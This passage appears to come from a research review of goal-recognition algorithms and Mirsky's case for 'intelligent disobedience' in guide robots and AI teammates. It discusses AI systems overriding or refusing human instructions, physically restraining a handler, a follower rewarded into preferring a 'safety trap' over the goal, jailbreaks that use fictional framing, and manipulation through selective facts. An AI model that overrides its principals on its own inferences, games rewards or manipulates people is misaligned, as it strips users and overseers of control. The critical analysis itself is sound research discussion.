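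The parking result makes GRAML look better than it is, because the comparison was with a version of DRACO that uses one policy for all goals. In *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) later benchmarked the original DRACO, which uses a separate policy for each goal. After seeing the first 30% of a parking manoeuvre, the original DRACO was right every time, compared with 93% for base-goal GRAML and 54% for the goal-conditioned version. DRACO also did better in a maze with a central obstacle, while base-goal GRAML did better in the four-room maze. If the goals rarely change and there is time to train, a separate policy for each goal may be the better choice.

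Elhadad and Mirsky's single policy did worse on the benchmark. In the four-room maze, it identified the goal only 22% of the time, about the same as guessing among five goals, and seeing more of the path did not help. It identified the goal at least 84% of the time on the robot arm, so the problem may be in learning a good policy for the whole maze.

GRAML may fail to recognise goals in areas that its base goals did not cover, and its accuracy falls as the number of candidate goals rises. The method in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) also compares the actor's path with examples for each goal, but it summarises the paths mathematically instead of training a network to embed them.

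### GRAIL and the walker who prefers the park

GRAQL and DRACO learn from rewards, so they model the actor as an agent trained to reach its goal efficiently. People often have other habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or their workplace to the southeast. Going north and then east to the store takes as long as going east and then north, but they prefer to go north first because that route passes through a park.

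One day, the person sets off east. A recogniser based only on efficiency cannot distinguish between the two destinations, because east is a good start for both. One that has learned from earlier walks would infer that the person is probably going to work.

GRAIL (Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning) therefore learns one policy per goal from demonstrations. The researchers tried three ways of learning it:

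- **Behavioural cloning** learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
- **GAIL** (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy against a second network that tries to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.
- **AIRL** (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is similar, but also learns a reward that would explain the demonstrations.

Behavioural cloning needs only the recordings, whereas the other two also have to practise in the environment.

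To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the observed actions with the actions that each policy predicts in the same states. The score for goal g is the negative mean squared error:

S_g = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here T is the number of observed actions, a_t is the action at step t, and π_g(s_t) is the action predicted by the policy for goal g. The recogniser chooses the goal with the highest score. For example, a step east can be written as (1, 0) and a step north as (0, 1). If the walker goes east and the store policy predicts north, the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, so the store scores −2. If the work policy predicts east, work scores 0, and the recogniser chooses work.

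### How GRAIL performed

The researchers recreated the walker's choice on a small grid with two goals. Their scripted actor always went north first when heading for one goal and east first when heading for the other. Given 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL had an F1 score of 1.0, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

This shows that GRAIL can use a habit that GRAQL misses, but the test was easy because the habit never varied and GRAIL had learned from demonstrations with the same habit. The goal of someone who takes the park route only four days out of five would be harder to recognise.

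In a second test, the actor made pointless about-turns along the way, and in a third it took the shortest path. The table shows F1 scores for the smallest and largest tasks in each test.

| Actor's behaviour | Goals | Path seen | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointless turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pointless turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
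| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

GRAIL helped most when there were many goals and the actor behaved inefficiently. When the actor took the shortest path, GRAQL's assumption was correct, and GRAQL beat behavioural cloning in all nine combinations of goals and visibility, but GAIL did better than GRAQL with six goals. The results varied a lot over the ten runs, so GRAQL's small lead with two goals and 10% of the shortest path visible could easily be chance.

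The researchers also tested GRAIL on a simulated robot arm with four targets, using only the first 2% of each movement. With noisy movements, behavioural cloning did best, and the F1 gain over DRACO was as much as 0.4. For clean movements, Elhadad and colleagues write in the introduction that GRAIL matched DRACO or did slightly worse, but in the results section they write that every version of GRAIL did better. Because of this conflict, it is safest not to count the clean-movement result for either method.

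On the grid, behavioural cloning took about 5 seconds to train per goal, compared with 300 for GRAQL. But someone has to supply the demonstrations. GRAIL learned from seven per goal on the grid and 150 on the arm, which would be a lot for a person to provide.

Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. GRAIL chooses from a fixed list of goals, so it cannot recognise any others. Each new goal needs its own demonstrations and training, which is the problem GRAML was meant to solve. The experiments were all simulated, with biases and noise that the researchers designed, so they do not show how well GRAIL would learn a real person's habits.

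### Teams and language models

All these recognisers observe one actor. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) extended GRAQL's approach to several actors whose goals and teams are both unknown. For example, two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings might be working together or separately.

In the test, four agents worked in two teams of two, each stacking blocks in its own workspace. With six possible team arrangements and 1,092 possible goals for each team, there were 6 × 1,092², or about 7.15 million, hypotheses. A single policy takes a possible team and goal as inputs and gives the probability of each agent's actions.

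A hypothesis's score is the sum of its two teams' scores, so adding each team's best score gives the highest score any hypothesis with that arrangement can reach. If this is lower than the ten best scores found so far, the recogniser can skip the arrangement. By the last step, it had to build only ten complete hypotheses to find the same top ten as a full search, and it was 2.4 to 2.9 times faster overall.

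The method identified every team and goal correctly by the end, but the researchers ran only five trials at each noise level. Without noise, it identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average but needed 6.4 to identify both goals. The task took only 7 steps, so an assistant would have little time left to help.

Other researchers have tried recognising goals without any task-specific training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of the environment, the candidate goals and some of the actor's actions, and asked which goals were most likely. They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. The table shows how often the answers included the true goal, averaged over four domains.

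| Actions observed | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, seems to have a large lead when few actions are visible, partly because it named 4.9 goals on average at that point, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and so had more chances to include the right one. GPT-4o barely benefited from seeing more actions. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and newer models may do better.

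The language models needed no training on the task, but their prompts included a formal description of every possible action, the kind of model GRAQL was designed to work without. Researchers also continue to work on handwritten models. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) combined probabilities with rules that break tasks into smaller ones, much as a plan library does, and improved on an existing recogniser that used such rules.

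## Mirsky's case that an AI teammate must recognise human plans

Mirsky treats goal recognition as one part of the larger problem of building a machine that can disobey a person for that person's benefit. In the 2025 talk *Bad AI, Good AI*, Mirsky presented GRAQL as progress on goal recognition. The other parts of the problem were deciding when to interrupt someone and working in close physical contact with them.

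Mirsky argues that AI teammates need to be capable of intelligent disobedience, which means departing from an instruction to serve the person's goal or safety, and that this depends on recognising what people plan to do. The idea is inspired by guide dogs. When a dog stalls, its handler can say "hop up" to make it move on, but trainers teach the dog to ignore the command if obeying would be dangerous.

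### The five-step model

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, proposed building a robot that could replace a guide dog. (Peter Stone is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin.) A guide dog costs more than $50,000 to breed, raise, train and place, and only about 2% of blind people work with one. The proposal concerns how the robot should make decisions and leaves its sensors and body to others. It divides intelligent disobedience into five steps, which Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, applies to AI teammates in general:

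1. Standing objectives: the robot understands the aims that always apply, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Current objective: it works out what the handler wants now, which is usually to reach a particular place.
3. Plan recognition: it infers how the handler intends to get there.
4. Consistency check: it compares that plan with the objectives.
5. Mediation: if there is a conflict, it decides what to do, from asking a question or suggesting another plan to refusing outright.

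In the 2021 example, a handler who wants to cross a road says "hop up" without knowing that a car is coming. There may be several crossings nearby, so the robot works out which one the handler means to use. It finds that moving forward would be unsafe and refuses. It can then wait for the car to pass or lead the handler to a different crossing.

Mirsky's later article has an example that depends more clearly on plan recognition. A handler tells a guide robot to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot safely use. The standing objective is safe travel, and the current objective is to reach the destination. The robot infers the rest of the route, finds the problem at the crossing, and proposes another route to the same destination while there is still time to take it.

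Mirsky also describes what disobedience might look like at six levels of autonomy, from a machine with no autonomy to one that could reject its whole mission.

### Which refusals need a plan

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. A good teammate serves the person's goal and safety, even when an instruction does not.
2. An instruction can be harmless in itself but belong to a plan that will fail or cause harm.
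3. To see this in time, the AI has to know the plan. To offer a better one, it has to know the goal.
4. An AI therefore has to recognise human plans before it can help safely or refuse an instruction well.

The conclusion is too broad, because the second premise is true of only some instructions. For example, a robot can refuse to step in front of a car without knowing where its handler is going, because it only has to detect the car and apply a safety rule.

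Mirsky and Stone partly accept this. They do not count a smart wheelchair that stops before a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it does not reason about its user's goal. But this makes the need for recognition partly a matter of definition. It also raises a difficulty for their own example, because a robot would refuse to walk into the path of a car whatever the destination, just as the wheelchair would stop at the wall. The handler's goal matters only when the robot looks for another way to reach it.

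| What the robot does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Refuses to step in front of a car | The hazard and a safety rule |
| Leads the handler to another crossing | The hazard and the destination |
| Objects to a safe turn because of a crossing further on | The hazard, the destination and the handler's intended route |

An AI teammate may have reason to depart from an instruction even when nobody is in danger. In *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021), Mirsky and Stone describe an intelligent cane that directs its user round a blocked route, because the user would otherwise have to turn back later. If the blockage is still some way off, the cane needs information about the user's intended route to give a useful warning.

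Even then, the robot may not have to infer much. If the handler has named the destination, the robot can plan a safe route itself. Plan recognition matters most when the person is leading and the robot receives only one instruction at a time.

### A follower that does not need the goal

Mirsky's later work supports this narrower version of the argument. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a handler and a guide dog as a leader and a follower. At each step, the leader proposes an action. If the follower obeys, the action happens, and if it disobeys, both stay where they are. An action can reach the goal, harm the leader or do neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart, but the leader can identify only the actions that reach the goal.

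The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action, loses one for blocking a harmless action, and gets nothing for reaching the goal. Its best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey all others. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the leader will reach the goal if a safe path exists and both sides play optimally.

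The game therefore gives the follower some information about the goal, but the follower has no use for it. Hornig and Mirsky see this as an advantage, because designers could build a follower that deals only with safety. Their model covers the standing objective and the consistency check but not plan recognition.

The game also shows what can go wrong without plan recognition. A "safety trap" is a group of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the group. In a trap, the leader can keep proposing harmful actions and the follower can keep collecting points for blocking them, so a follower with these rewards prefers a trap to the goal. While a goal-reaching action is available, the leader can insist on it, since the follower loses a point for each refusal. Once they are in a trap, the leader is safe but cannot reach the goal. A robot that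 recognised the plan might have suggested another route earlier, but the follower in the game can only obey or disobey.

The follower also never mistakes a harmful action for a safe one, and the environment never changes. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that neither is true of a real street.

### Earlier work on refusing commands

Researchers had already built robots that reject commands. Mirsky credits Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz with a procedure for deciding whether to accept a command and for explaining a refusal. The procedure accounted for competing goals, social obligations and the expected consequences of obeying. According to Mirsky, a robot using command rejection makes an immediate decision about one instruction, whereas a robot using intelligent disobedience also considers the plan that the instruction serves.

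The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a robot that considers consequences is already looking ahead. But the handler reaches the dangerous crossing only by giving more instructions after the turn, and the robot needs plan recognition to predict them.

Alexandra Coman and David Aha's broader framework, "AI rebel agents", includes agents that disobey by mistake or for their own reasons, while Mirsky and Stone limit intelligent disobedience to acts that serve the person. Their framework also covers what happens after a refusal, which the five steps largely leave out. For example, a robot that changes the route still has to guide the handler along the new one and explain the change in a way they can accept.

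Mirsky also cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, as a promising approach. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a person and an AI pursuing a shared reward that the AI does not know at first. Teaching, learning and communication become part of the task. The AI tries to learn what the person values, whereas a plan recogniser tries to infer how they intend to act. A robot might learn that a handler prefers quiet streets but be unable to predict which crossing they are heading for, or it might recognise their route without learning that they chose it for the quiet.

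*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows their orders literally. This supports Mirsky's first premise but doesn't establish the third, because the robot is inferring preferences and may not need to know the person's plan.

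### Could the AI simply ask?

An AI teammate needs to know the human's plan, but it may not have to infer that plan from actions. A robot that can talk could ask the handler where they are going and which way they want to go, and sequential plan recognition is itself a way of recognising plans by asking. The robot must still judge danger itself, since the handler cannot see a car coming. Whether to ask or infer depends largely on how much of a burden the question would be.

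Mirsky, Macke and colleagues (2020), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, studied goal recognition in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates without coordinating beforehand. In their simulation, a worker walks across a grid to a workstation and a fetcher has to bring the right tool from a toolbox. The fetcher can ask about the worker's goal. The worker always answers truthfully, but each of them uses a step on the exchange.

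In an example with three stations, the fetcher takes six steps to reach the toolbox, whichever tool it needs. The worker can take up to nine steps before it becomes clear whether they are going to station 1 or station 2. If they are going to station 3, this is clear within five steps. The zone of querying, when a question is worth asking, therefore begins at step six, as the fetcher chooses a tool. That is the best time to ask whether the worker is going to station 1 or station 2. If the fetcher asks later, it may have to wait at the toolbox.

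The researchers then tested this timing rule on 100 random grids, each with 400 stations. The fetcher could ask whether the goal was in a particular half of the remaining stations, and could keep asking until the goal was clear. With the rule, it took an average of 3.65 more steps than a fetcher that knew the goal from the start, compared with 7.25 more for the best method without the rule. A perfect plan averaged 65 steps.

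But the researchers left the question "What is your goal?" out of this test because asking it would always take the same number of steps. In this simulation it takes one step, so asking outright would have beaten the timing rule on average. If people could answer as easily as the simulated worker, the objection would largely succeed for goals, though a whole plan takes longer to describe.

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a robot's questions disrupt people by recreating the task with a real robot. Thirty participants aged 18 to 22, mostly science and engineering students, walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words, which they wrote down on arrival. The robot, controlled by a hidden operator, had to bring a pen of the right colour. Each participant completed one control trial without a question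 and then 15 trials with one, for a total of 450 trials with questions. The researchers varied the questions' wording and timing, and the distance between the person and the robot, from 1.2 to 5 metres.

The questions had almost no measurable effect on memory. Participants recalled about 75% of the words with or without an interruption. Only one of 27 comparisons with the control was statistically significant, and with that many tests it could easily be chance. In that one, the share of written words that were correct fell from 97.9% to 95.7% when the robot asked from five metres away.

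Participants nevertheless rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked a question, whatever the wording, timing or distance (p < 0.01), though the difference was often less than one point on a five-point scale. They found the robot significantly more distracting only when it asked from five metres away or when it asked the open question "What station are you going to?", which would have been the most efficient question in the simulation.

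The experiment's control trial always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the fall in ratings. Mannem and colleagues also point out that the memory task may have been too hard or too easy to reveal a loss. Participants might have been more forgiving if they had seen a question prevent a mistake, but the robot brought the correct pen even after a wrong answer.

In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), Amitai, Mirsky and Amir found that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but did not improve performance. An AI may therefore seem a better teammate because it shows that it has thought about someone's goal, without being more useful. A test of Mirsky's argument has to measure whether recognition improves the AI's help.

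Asking also has practical limits. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests for approval burden users, and that consulting a person helps little if they lack the time, context or expertise to decide. A guide robot cannot discuss what to do while a car approaches, but asking once about the destination at the start of a walk may be safer than guessing.

### Wrong inferences and misuse

Suppose the handler turns towards the dangerous crossing but means to stop at a shop before reaching it. A robot that infers the wrong plan would steer them away from a safe walk. GRAIL's tests with habitual behaviour showed that such mistakes are likely if the recogniser assumes that people always take efficient routes. A robot that only stops for cars can misjudge the street, but one that objects to a plan can also misjudge the handler's intentions.

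The harm depends on how the robot intervenes, because a handler can refuse a suggested route but loses control over where they go if the robot physically holds them back. Mirsky and Stone write that the robot will need a reasonable amount of force to stop a handler, and should be certain enough of the objectives before overriding a command, but they do not say how certain. In the 2026 report, Mirsky and colleagues argue that an AI should recognise when its reading of a person is too unreliable to act on without clarification, verification or restraint. It would be sensible for the robot to reserve force for immediate dangers it can perceive, and to respond to an inferred plan with a suggestion or a question.

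Mirsky also warns that people could exploit an AI's ability to disobey. Users already try to get round language models' safety rules by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If a model can override instructions for a good enough reason, someone may invent a reason for it to override its own safeguards. Mirsky calls for a second layer of protection for this ability, but does not explain how it would work.

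Knowing someone's goals also makes it easier to manipulate them. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, can support deception as well as cooperation. An assistant can steer a decision without lying by choosing which facts to mention. For example, a guide robot could recommend a route past a particular shop and mention only that the route is safe.

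These papers give less attention to surveillance. A guide robot that predicts its handler's movements could produce a detailed record of the handler's life, which others might want to use. Mirsky and Stone suggest it might be desirable for assistive robots to gather research data unrelated to the handler's goals, but they do not discuss whether the handler would have to agree.

Mirsky proposes three conditions for research on disobedient AI. The AI and its human teammates should fully share their objectives, so researchers should begin with cooperative settings such as guide robots before considering law enforcement. The AI should have clear limits on when it may act on its own. Human designers should keep ultimate control, for example over the thresholds at which a surgical robot acts in an emergency.

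Shared objectives would rule out deliberate manipulation by the AI, but a robot can share all of its handler's goals and still misread their route. Shared objectives are also hard to guarantee, because the company that makes the robot may have other interests. Clear limits can be difficult to write. Mirsky gives the example that a robot moving among people should always avoid collisions, but the same article argues that strict avoidance can make robots overcautious and that people sometimes welcome contact. The third condition gives control to the designers, who will not be there when the robot refuses to take a turn. The handler also needs a way to overrule the robot, at least when the danger depends on a guess about where the handler is going.
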